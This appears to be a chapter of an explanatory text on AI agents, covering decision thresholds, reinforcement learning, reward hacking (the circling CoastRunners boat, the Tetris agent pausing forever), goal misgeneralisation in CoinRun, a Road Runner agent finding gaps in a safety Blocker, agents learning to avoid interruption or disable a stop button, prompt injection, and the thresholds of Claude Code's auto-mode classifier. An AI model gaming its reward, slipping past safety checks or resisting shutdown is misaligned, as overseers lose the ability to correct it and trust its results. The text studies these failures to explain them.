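Deleting beats leaving when $20.5p > 20$, or $p > 0.976$. Asking beats leaving when $0.5p > 0.1$, or $p > 0.2$. Deleting beats asking when $20p > 19.9$, or $p > 0.995$. The assistant should therefore leave a message alone when $p$ is below 0.2, ask about it when $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.995, and delete it without asking when $p$ is above 0.995.

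| Probability that deletion is right | Delete | Ask | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −17.95 | −0.05 | 0 | Leave |
| 0.60 | −7.70 | 0.20 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.999 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0 | Delete |

At a probability of 0.98, deleting the message is better than leaving it, but asking is better still. The option to ask lowers the acceptable error rate for deleting without asking from about one mistake in 41 deletions to one in 200. The second figure is the time a question takes divided by the time a mistake wastes. The half-minute saved by a correct deletion doesn't affect it, because the owner gets that saving whether or not the assistant asks first. If a question took more than about 0.49 minutes, asking would never be the best choice, and the assistant would go back to the single threshold of 0.976.

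The calculation assumes above all that the owner recognises and refuses every wrong deletion, so the value of asking doesn't include the 20-minute loss. If she sometimes clicks yes without reading, some of that loss must be counted, and asking is worth less. The calculation also assumes that she always answers, that the fiftieth question of the day is no more of a burden than the first, and that a refused deletion leaves the message in place. It treats junk left in the inbox as no worse than having no assistant, and counts one 20-minute loss as equal to 200 six-second interruptions. It also takes the probabilities and losses as correct and treats each message as a separate decision.

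The threshold can be lower if mistakes do less harm, and reducing that harm is one of Horvitz's principles. LookOut's draft appointments were easy to correct, and when it couldn't identify a date, it showed the relevant week instead of guessing a day. If the mail assistant moved suspected junk to a folder where the owner could recover a message in two minutes, its threshold for acting without asking could drop from 0.995 to 0.95.

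### Probabilities that match what happens

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. About 90% of the messages it gives a 0.9 probability of being junk should be junk. A calibrated classifier isn't necessarily accurate. One that gives every message the overall rate of junk as its probability is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which messages to delete.

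Small errors in the estimated probability matter a great deal when the threshold is high. Suppose the assistant gives each of 1,000 messages a 0.998 probability of being junk, but only 95% of them are. It deletes them all without asking. The 950 correct deletions save 475 minutes and the 50 wrong ones waste 1,000, so the owner loses nearly nine hours. Asking her about every message would have saved her more than six hours.

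The owner also needs a lot of evidence to tell whether the assistant is good enough. In 200 deletions, an assistant that is wrong 0.5% of the time will make one mistake on average, and one that is wrong 2% of the time will make four. But the worse assistant still has about a 9% chance of making at most one mistake, so a record that good over 200 deletions isn't very reassuring.

The training data can also distort the probabilities. Horvitz first trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If only one message in ten is relevant in a real mailbox, a classifier trained on that even mixture will give probabilities that are too high unless someone corrects them. A score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one on the training mixture. Correcting for the real mailbox divides those odds by nine, so the true probability is 0.5. Horvitz reports no test of how well LookOut's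 probabilities matched what users went on to do. This may not have mattered much for a harmless action such as opening a calendar.

### Unknown costs, new situations and long tasks

The owner's 20 minutes is an average, and her estimate of it may be poor if the worst cases are rare. Suppose one wrong deletion in a hundred loses the firm a concert hall's business, which takes 40 hours of work to replace. The average time lost to a wrong deletion then rises from 20 minutes to about 44, and the threshold for acting without asking rises from 0.995 to about 0.998. Until the firm has lost such a customer, it may have no reason to suspect that its threshold is too low. Horvitz's utilities also measure value to the user. If a wrong deletion leaves a customer waiting at home for a tuner who never comes, the customer's wasted afternoon counts only if somebody has included it in the utilities.

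Probabilities estimated from old data can also become wrong when the world changes. If the firm starts taking bookings through a website whose automatic messages look like advertising, a classifier trained on last year's mail may give them a high probability of being junk. A linear classifier just adds up its weights, so it may return 0.999 for a kind of message it has never processed. Maes and Kozierok's confidence measure handles this better because it falls when few stored situations are close to the new one. Their agent also discarded its oldest examples to keep up with changing habits, and LookOut kept collecting examples by recording whether the user opened her calendar soon after reading a message.

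But an assistant that learns from its user's reactions gets fewer of them as it does more by itself. If it asks about a message, it learns whether deletion was right. If it deletes the message without asking, it learns this only if the owner reads the report of its actions or a customer complains. It therefore has the least information about its mistakes in the range where no person checks its decisions. The firm could correct for this by having the assistant ask about a random sample of the messages it would otherwise delete, which would take six seconds per message.

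Long tasks cause a different problem, because the calculation covers only one decision at a time. If an assistant carries out 100 steps, each with an independent 99.5% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 61%. In practice the steps aren't independent. An assistant that misreads the calendar and offers a customer Friday may then turn away another customer who wants Friday, and confirm the booking with the tuner. Both later steps look correct given what the assistant has recorded, so their probabilities can be high even though the plan is wrong. The harm from the first mistake depends on how many later actions rely on it, and a threshold set for one message at a time doesn't account for that. To account for it, the assistant would have to value each action by everything likely to follow from it, which is the problem reinforcement learning tries to solve.

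## What changed when agents learned their behaviour by deep reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward, and training gradually changes the policy so that it collects more reward. People decide what earns reward without specifying how the agent should behave. The idea is decades old, but in the 2010s researchers combined it with deep neural networks, and agents learned to do things that nobody had managed to write down as rules.

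### Rewards now and rewards later

At each step the agent is in some state. For the piano tuners' assistant, the state might be the unread messages, the calendar and every promise the firm has made. The agent takes an action, such as offering a Friday appointment, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The usual theory assumes that the state includes everything about the past that matters for the future.

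What counts is the total reward over time, not the reward at any one step. The total normally gives less weight to rewards that come later:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as $0.9^3 \times 10$, or 7.29.

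The value of an action, written $Q(s,a)$, is the discounted total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and makes the best choices from then on. If offering Friday pleases the customer but leads to a double booking two days later, the offer has a low value even though its immediate reward is high. An agent that knew all the values could take the whole future into account just by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

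The agent doesn't know the values at first, so it has to estimate them. Q-learning, one of the classic methods, keeps a table with an estimate for every combination of state and action and corrects one entry after each step:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

The bracket contains a new estimate of the value, which is the sum of the reward $r$ the agent has just received and the discounted value of the best action in the new state $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

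Suppose the table gives "offer Friday" a value of 2. The assistant makes the offer, receives a reward of 1, and arrives in a state where the best action has a value of 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fresh estimate is $1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.7$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new value is

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 3.7 = 2.17$$

One experience changes the estimate only slightly, because the customer might have been unusually easy to please. Over many repetitions, a late reward or loss also changes the table's values for earlier actions. A double booking first lowers the value of the action just before it, then the one before that, until the original offer has a low value too.

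The agent also has to try actions that look poor, in case its estimates are wrong. Under a common policy, it picks the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action otherwise. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the task meets certain mathematical conditions, the estimates converge to the true values. For the piano tuners, the agent would have to double-book real customers to learn how much harm a double booking does. Researchers therefore did much of the early work in games, where mistakes harmed no one.

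### From a table to a deep network

A table works only when there are few states. Even a screen of 84 by 84 black-or-white pixels can show $2^{7056}$ different pictures, so an agent that plays from the screen will hardly ever see the same one twice. A deep network can replace the table by taking the picture as input and computing a value for each action. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, or weights, to bring each value closer to the fresh estimate. Similar pictures tend to produce similar values, so the agent can choose sensibly in states it has never seen.

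In 2015, Google DeepMind published results for the deep Q-network, or DQN, an agent that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. It received only the pixels on the screen, the game score and the set of available actions (Kumaran and Hassabis, *From Pixels to Actions*, 2015). DeepMind used the same network design and settings for 49 games, from boxing to car racing. DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of them. In more than half, it reached over 75% of a professional games tester's level, on a scale where random play counts as zero.

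Much of this success depended on experience replay. DQN stored its past play and trained on random samples of it, not just on its most recent play. When the researchers switched replay off, performance fell severely.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. DQN learned, without being programmed to do so, to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball went through and knocked out bricks from behind. Learning values is meant to produce this kind of strategy, in which careful play now earns points later.

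### Learning Go without human games

DQN learned by playing against a fixed program. If an agent instead plays a copy of itself, its opponent improves at the same rate, so the games never become too easy or too hard. DeepMind used this method, called self-play, for the board game Go. Its program AlphaGo learned first from the moves of human experts and then from self-play, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. The following year, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. This version began with random moves and trained without any human games.

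AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs for any position: a probability for each possible move, and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program also searches ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and uses the network to choose which lines to explore and to evaluate where they lead. The search usually finds much stronger moves than the network alone would choose. After the game, training adjusts the network to match both the search and the result, by reducing this quantity for each position:

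$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

Here $v$ is the network's estimate of the result and $z$ is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The network gives move $a$ the probability $p_a$, and the search gives it $\pi_a$. The first term shrinks as the network predicts winners better, and the second shrinks as its move probabilities approach those of the search. The full formula also has a term that keeps the weights small. The improved network then makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

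The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days without human intervention, playing 4.9 million games against itself. Silver and his team then tested it against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the conditions of that match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for about 40 days and played 29 million games against itself. It won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that used human data and had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

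For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate human experts. That network was better at predicting expert moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero learned some familiar patterns, such as standard corner sequences, but eventually came to prefer variations that players hadn't known. It learned ladders, which are long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in its training.

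These results show that an agent can exceed its makers' knowledge of a task, but Go is unusually well suited to this kind of learning. A computer can play millions of games quickly, and the rules determine who has won, so the reward measures precisely what the designers want. A piano-tuning firm has no comparable rule for judging whether an agent has given good customer service.

### A score in place of instructions

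Programmers still write code for a learning agent, but the code covers how the weights change during training, how the score works and what the agent can observe. The weights determine how the agent behaves. A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY to see the rule behind a question, and after Knight Capital's losses investigators could point to the function that had lost its counter. No line of DQN's code corresponds to digging a tunnel, and reading the code doesn't show why the agent moved left. A researcher can inspect every weight and repeat every calculation without finding a reason that a person would accept.

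Designers of rule-based agents had to anticipate situations and write down what to do in each. With reinforcement learning, they instead have to choose a score that is high only when the agent does what people want, and training situations varied enough to teach the intended behaviour. They can get either wrong, and two experiments with video games became the standard examples.

### The boat that never finished the race

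OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

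An invented calculation shows why this pays. Suppose the course has 20 targets worth one point each, and the race ends at the finishing line. A boat that completes the course can't earn more than 20 points. A boat in the lagoon earns three points every ten steps for as long as it likes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the circling is worth

$$\frac{3}{1 - 0.99^{10}} \approx 31$$

Circling was therefore the better policy by the only measure that training used. DeepMind (2020) classes the targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for steps towards a goal. Such rewards make learning easier when the goal is far off, but they can change which policy is best. One safe way to design them is to add reward for each gain in some measure of progress and subtract it for each loss, so that a boat gains nothing by returning to where it started.

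Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that the people who set the score did not want. Other agents besides the boat have done this. In the Atari game Road Runner, agents learned to die at a precise moment on the first level, because this let them repeat part of it and earn more points than on the harder second level. An agent that learned to play Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing.

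*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* studies when a change of policy can raise a stand-in score while lowering the score that people care about. If the agent may use any policy, including those that choose at random with any set of probabilities, this is always possible when the two scores rank policies differently, unless one of them is the same for every policy. For more limited sets of policies, safe pairs of scores do exist. The theorem about unrestricted policies proves that a harmful policy with a better stand-in score is available, but not that training will find it.

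OpenAI's proposed remedies included letting the agent imitate people, having people judge its attempts, and training it on many similar games so that it could infer the usual goal of a racing game. Its researchers thought that even a little human feedback might have stopped the circling, which seems likely because a person watching would soon have noticed the fire.

### The coin at the end of the level

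In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied a failure that a better score would not have prevented. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns any, so the score rewards exactly what the designers want. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all of which had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

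The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" had always earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

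The problem is hard to see from the success rate alone. *CoinRun (2023)* repeated the experiment, and its trained agent still got the coin in 59.13% of levels because the coin often lay in the agent's path. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference might just mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see the coin, so saying that it ignores the coin is slightly too strong.

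The researchers had to run experiments to find out what the agent had learned. Their training method uses two connected networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. They first compared the critic's estimates at different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no measurable difference. To find out what raised the estimates there, they then looked at which pixels affected the estimates most. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. Enemies and saws sometimes stood out too, and the researchers couldn't tell from the pictures alone whether the coin mattered.

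The researchers tested whether the agent was heading for the wall by making the wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The actor and critic had learned different goals from the same training, and neither goal was to reach the coin.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization (2022)*, by another team, reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to teach an agent to find them anywhere. Both remedies worked because the researchers already knew that position was the problem. The 100,000 original levels varied in other ways, but not in where the coin was.

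Agents showed the same pattern in other games. Langosco's team trained an agent in mazes to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept running to that corner after they moved the cheese. They rewarded another agent only for opening chests, and trained it in levels with twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

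The boat earned a high reward for behaviour its designers didn't want, because the score rewarded the wrong thing. CoinRun's score was right, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so an agent that had learned to go right behaved exactly like one that had learned to get the coin. The agent then earned a low reward in the changed levels. A designer can discover the boat's problem by watching it during training, but nobody could have discovered the CoinRun agent's problem that way.

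The mail assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose the firm rewards it for sending each customer her preferred tuner, and throughout training that tuner happens to be first in the list. The assistant could learn to pick the first name and make no mistakes until somebody sorts the list alphabetically, after which it would book the wrong tuners.

A written rule could contain the same mistake, but the owner could read "pick the first name" and object. Russell and Norvig hoped that learning would free agents from assumptions like the dung beetle's. The CoinRun agent learned its assumption from experience, but once training stopped, it couldn't revise that assumption any more than the beetle could. Reward hacking still occurs in current language-model agents, which sometimes cheat in evaluations, and developers can't read these agents' goals from their weights either.

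Langosco's team argues that a competent agent with a wrong goal could do more damage than an incompetent one, because it can use its abilities to reach very bad outcomes. Their experiments can't test this, since the worst outcome was that the agent missed a coin. The experiments do show that an agent can be competent and still pursue the wrong goal, so good performance in training is weak evidence about what an agent will do elsewhere.

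### A person who blocks catastrophes

An agent that learns by trial and error can do harm before it has learned anything useful. Unless it has a good model of its surroundings, it can learn that an action is disastrous only by trying it or something similar. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a human in the loop could prevent such harm during training by watching the agent and blocking its worst actions.

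The person saw each state and the action the agent proposed. If the action was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. All other actions went ahead, even clumsy ones. After 4.5 hours the researchers paused the game and trained a classifier, the "Blocker", to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then took over permanently, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

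Dying in an Atari game harms nobody, so the researchers chose which events to count as catastrophes. The Blocker gave each action a score, as the mail classifiers of the 1990s did with each message. The researchers set the threshold for blocking low enough to catch every catastrophe they knew of, and accepted that it would also block some harmless actions. The table compares agents without oversight to agents overseen first by a person and then by the Blocker.

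| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | No oversight | Person, then Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | More than 10,000 catastrophes; one death per 200 frames | One death per 10,000 frames |

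In Pong, the Blocker also worked on agents it hadn't trained with, including one the researchers had earlier rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. All of them still mastered the game.

The researchers also tried a simpler method, penalising catastrophes heavily without blocking them. Agents trained this way caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but never stopped causing them completely. In Pong, the cause was a weakness of neural networks called catastrophic forgetting. The agent learned to avoid the forbidden zone, so it stopped receiving the penalty, and later changes to its weights gradually erased what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The agent stopped attempting catastrophic actions entirely only when the researchers froze its weights and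 made it always choose its most probable action. An agent may therefore need its safeguard for as long as it keeps learning.

Road Runner was harder because there are many ways to die, and because dying at the right moment earned points. An early Blocker kept deaths low for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, the enemy that kills it. The Blocker failed to block this, probably because it had never encountered a death like it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

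The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker. Retraining it cut the death rate by a factor of 20, but not to zero. The agent sometimes found a gap in the Blocker by chance, through random exploration, and because the gap led to points, training reinforced the actions that had got through it. A safeguard that works on an agent's ordinary behaviour can therefore fail once the agent has trained against it for long enough.

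The method also needs a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for each observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives a little over four hours.

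A new Pong agent attempts catastrophes often, so the person quickly collects 120 examples to teach the Blocker that the paddle shouldn't go near the bottom of the screen. An agent already trained in a similar game might attempt a catastrophe only once every 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would then take 110 days without a break. For Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms, the researchers considered a Blocker that would stop the agent from walking off ledges. An agent might need 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges, and a person would need at least a year to watch them.

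Training a Blocker takes more human time when the agent is safer, because the person spends nearly all of that time watching harmless actions. The researchers suggested calling the person only when the agent approaches something dangerous or unfamiliar, but whatever decides when to call must not miss a new kind of catastrophe.

Their experiments also made the person's job easy. A last-moment correction could avert every catastrophe, and the researchers slowed the games down to give the person time to make it. Software as fast as Knight Capital's router would leave no time for a correction.

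### When the agent learns from being stopped

Each interruption also becomes part of the agent's experience, so it can affect what the agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. The owner cares more about the boxes outside, but it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it in before it earns anything.

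A trip outside now earns 0.5 on average. If sorting and fetching take about equally long, the robot earns more by staying indoors, and it will learn to do so even though the owner never wanted that. Worse, if a robot can earn more when nobody stops it and can disable its stop button, training may reinforce doing so. The robot doesn't need to fear being switched off for this to happen, because it learns to avoid whatever reduces its reward, including having the button pressed.

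Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to model the interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy, as if the robot itself had chosen to go indoors, rather than as part of the task. They call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Q-learning can already do this. Its update uses the value of the *best* next action, whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the value of the action that the agent really takes next. In the earlier example, the old value was 2, the reward 1 and the best next value 3. Suppose a person now interrupts and forces a next action with a value of 0. Q-learning still arrives at 2.17, but Sarsa arrives at

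$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (1 + 0.9 \times 0) = 1.9$$

Sarsa can lower an action's value because a person interrupted the agent after it. If this happens often enough, the agent will avoid the action. Orseau and Armstrong change Sarsa's update to replace the action forced by the interruption with one drawn from the agent's own policy. They prove that this version and Q-learning are safely interruptible under certain conditions.

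The guarantee holds only if the task has a finite number of states and the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes tasks where accidents can be irreversible, and preventing such accidents is a strong reason to have a stop button. The reward function must also be correct already, so the result doesn't help with a boat that circles for points. Finally, the guarantee applies only in the limit of endless training, so it doesn't cover an agent that has trained for a week in a warehouse.

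The agent must also keep exploring, which it can't do if people always interrupt it in the same situation. In the proof, the agent therefore sometimes disregards an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong show that one sufficient schedule is for the agent to obey with probability $1 - c/\log t$ after $t$ steps, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$, an agent that had already trained for a million steps would still have about a 7% chance of disregarding an interruption at each step. A smaller constant reduces that chance but slows exploration.

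"Safely Interruptible Agents" extends the result to a much wider range of tasks, but only for an idealised agent that no computer could run. It leaves open whether the result covers methods that adjust the policy directly without first learning a table of values, a broad family that includes the CoinRun agent's training method. It also doesn't solve the case of a scheduled interruption, such as a shutdown every night at two. The agent should know about such an interruption so that it can put down what it is carrying, but it still shouldn't resist.

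Sometimes researchers deliberately let an agent learn from interruptions. *UniIntervene++ (2026)*, a paper on training robots in the real world, describes an earlier method, RLIF, that treats the start of a human takeover as a negative reward. The robot then learns to avoid the situations that make people step in. This is useful if the robot can avoid takeovers only by doing the task better, but dangerous if it can also hide its mistakes or block the operator. In UniIntervene++, a second learning agent decides when to take over from the robot, what correction to make and when to hand control back, while a person remains as a backstop.

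## How did language models become agents, and how far do they now work alone?

DQN and the CoinRun agent started with random behaviour and learned a game by playing it, whereas developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. By itself, the model only turns text into more text, so it can produce instructions for rebooking a piano tuning but can't open a calendar. It becomes part of an agent when somebody places it inside a program that carries out some of its output as actions and returns the results to the model.

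### One message in four passes

Engineers call the surrounding program a harness or a scaffold. Each time the harness runs the model, it supplies a context, which is all the text the model receives for that run. Suppose the piano tuners replace their old assistant with a language-model agent. The context begins with the firm's instructions (offer customers a free slot, never promise a refund) and descriptions of the three tools for searching the calendar, holding a slot and sending mail. The message from the customer who can't make Thursday comes next.

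The model can write ordinary prose or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The harness checks each output for tool calls.

| Pass | The model's output | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call to search the calendar from Thursday to Saturday | Runs the search and adds the result to the context: Friday at ten is free |
| 2 | A call to hold Friday at ten | Marks the slot in the calendar and adds a confirmation |
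| 3 | A call to send a reply offering Friday | Shows the owner the draft and waits; when she clicks yes, sends it and records that it has gone |
| 4 | A one-line summary, with no tool call | Stops |

In symbols, one pass is

$$y_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = (c_t,\; y_t,\; o_{t+1})$$

Here $c_t$ is the context at pass $t$, $y_t$ is the output, $o_{t+1}$ is the result of the tool call, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The symbol $\sim$ means that the harness draws the output at random, using probabilities that the model calculates, so two runs on the same message can differ. The weights stay the same from one pass to the next, so in pass 3 the assistant's only information about passes 1 and 2 comes from the record. If a job runs so long that the record no longer fits, the harness has to shorten it and may drop something important.

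The permission prompt in pass 3 appears after the model has written the reply but before the harness sends it. If the owner clicks no, the harness adds her refusal to the context and runs the model again. The next output may be an offer of another slot, a question about what was wrong, or an attempt at much the same thing with a different tool. The owner can change the settings to require permission before every tool call (step-by-step approval) or only before calls that send mail, without changing the model's weights.

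This assistant will probably cope with the customer who can't read the tuner's handwriting, although nobody wrote an exception for her. But the firm's ban on refunds is now weaker than an if-then rule, because a sentence in the context makes the assistant less likely to promise a refund without ruling it out. To rule it out, the firm would have to add a check to the harness, such as one that holds back any reply containing the word "refund". The customer's message enters the same context as the firm's instructions, so it can contain text meant to redirect the assistant, an attack called prompt injection.

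### From prompts to training on whole tasks

Early language-model agents relied on hand-built loops around models that nobody had trained to act. In *ReAct* (2022), Yao and colleagues put one or two worked examples into the prompt, each alternating a written thought, an action and the action's result. The model continued the pattern, and ordinary code carried out the actions. This method beat agents trained on the task with imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points in a text game about household chores and by 10 points in a simulated online shop. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, still lists ReAct among the scaffolds METR chose from in 2026.

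AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released in the spring of 2023, introduced the loop to a wide audience. The user typed in a role and some goals. The program then used standing instructions to prompt OpenAI's GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and the next command. By default, AutoGPT waited for the user's approval before each command, but users could approve a batch of steps in advance or switch on a "continuous mode" that required no approval. It often got stuck repeating searches it had already made. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, not to finish long jobs in Richards's loop, and small error rates add up quickly over many steps.

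Reinforcement learning offered a way to train models on whole tasks. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained DeepSeek-R1. The company gave an experimental version, R1-Zero, problems in subjects such as maths and programming whose answers a program could check. It rewarded the model mainly for correct answers and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The model's success rate on a 2024 American maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

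For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and training compares the reward $r_i$ of each answer with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an $A_i$ of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, so the problems have to be hard but ones the model can sometimes solve.

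R1-Zero wrote its answers without tools, but the same calculation works if each attempt is a complete agent run, with dozens of tool calls and one reward at the end. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey by Sang and colleagues, calls the result a shift to "model-native" agents. In the older pipelines, hand-written code around the model organised its planning, memory and tool use. A model-native agent learns much of this during training.

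To train the mail assistant this way, a developer could build a thousand imaginary mailboxes and run the assistant eight times on each. After each run, a program would check that the customer has an appointment and that no tuner has two at once. Runs in which the assistant searched the calendar again just before holding a slot would pass slightly more often, and training would make that habit more common without anyone writing a rule for it. But this check has the same kind of flaw as the score for the boat in the lagoon, because an assistant could also pass it by booking the customer for Friday without asking her.

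Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks that a program can mark. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that it has driven gains in coding and maths but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist picks a new research direction. It is also harder to apply when success depends on whether a customer felt well treated.

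### Rules, thresholds and learned parts in one agent

These agents still use hand-written rules. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a setting in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews most of the agent's actions.

| Part of the agent | What determines its behaviour |
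|---|---|
| The loop, the tools and the format of a tool call | Code that people wrote |
| Permission rules, such as "always allow this command" | Rules that users and administrators wrote |
| The check on each remaining action | A classifier, which also works from written rules about secrets and where they may go |
| The return to manual approval | Two thresholds: three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session |
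| The choice of the next action, when to ask and when to stop | Mostly what the model learned in training |

The permission rules apply first, so an action that a rule allows doesn't reach the classifier. But while auto mode is on, Anthropic suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. It does much the same job as the Blocker in the Atari experiments. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user.

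The classifier should never approve certain kinds of action, such as sending code or secrets to an outside address. People wrote this rule, but the classifier still has to recognise when a command breaks it, so the rule is only as reliable as the classifier's judgement.

The thresholds of three and twenty are much cruder than Horvitz's because they count blocked actions regardless of how much harm each would have done. If an agent has a disastrous command blocked and then continues another way, that block counts no more towards alerting the user than a block on something trivial. In both cases, the user depends on the agent to ask or on the classifier to block the next attempt too.

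### Measuring ability by the length of a task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed METR's time horizon, the most widely cited measure of what such agents can do. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

METR first pays experienced professionals to do the tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

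$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours and $\beta$ is 1. The curve then predicts 80% success on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 10% on tasks of 36 hours. Anyone who needs four successes in five should therefore go by the one-hour figure.

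The curve shows average success over many tasks, so the odds on a single task can be quite different. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it estimated at the time as about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The outcome varied from run to run only on the rest. A user who asks it to retry a failed task may therefore see it fail again.

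Horizons have grown quickly. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision of its tests, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, against 196 days over the series since 2019. Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months. In a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 17 if it doubled every 89 days, 8 if it doubled every four months, and less than 4 if it doubled every 196 days.

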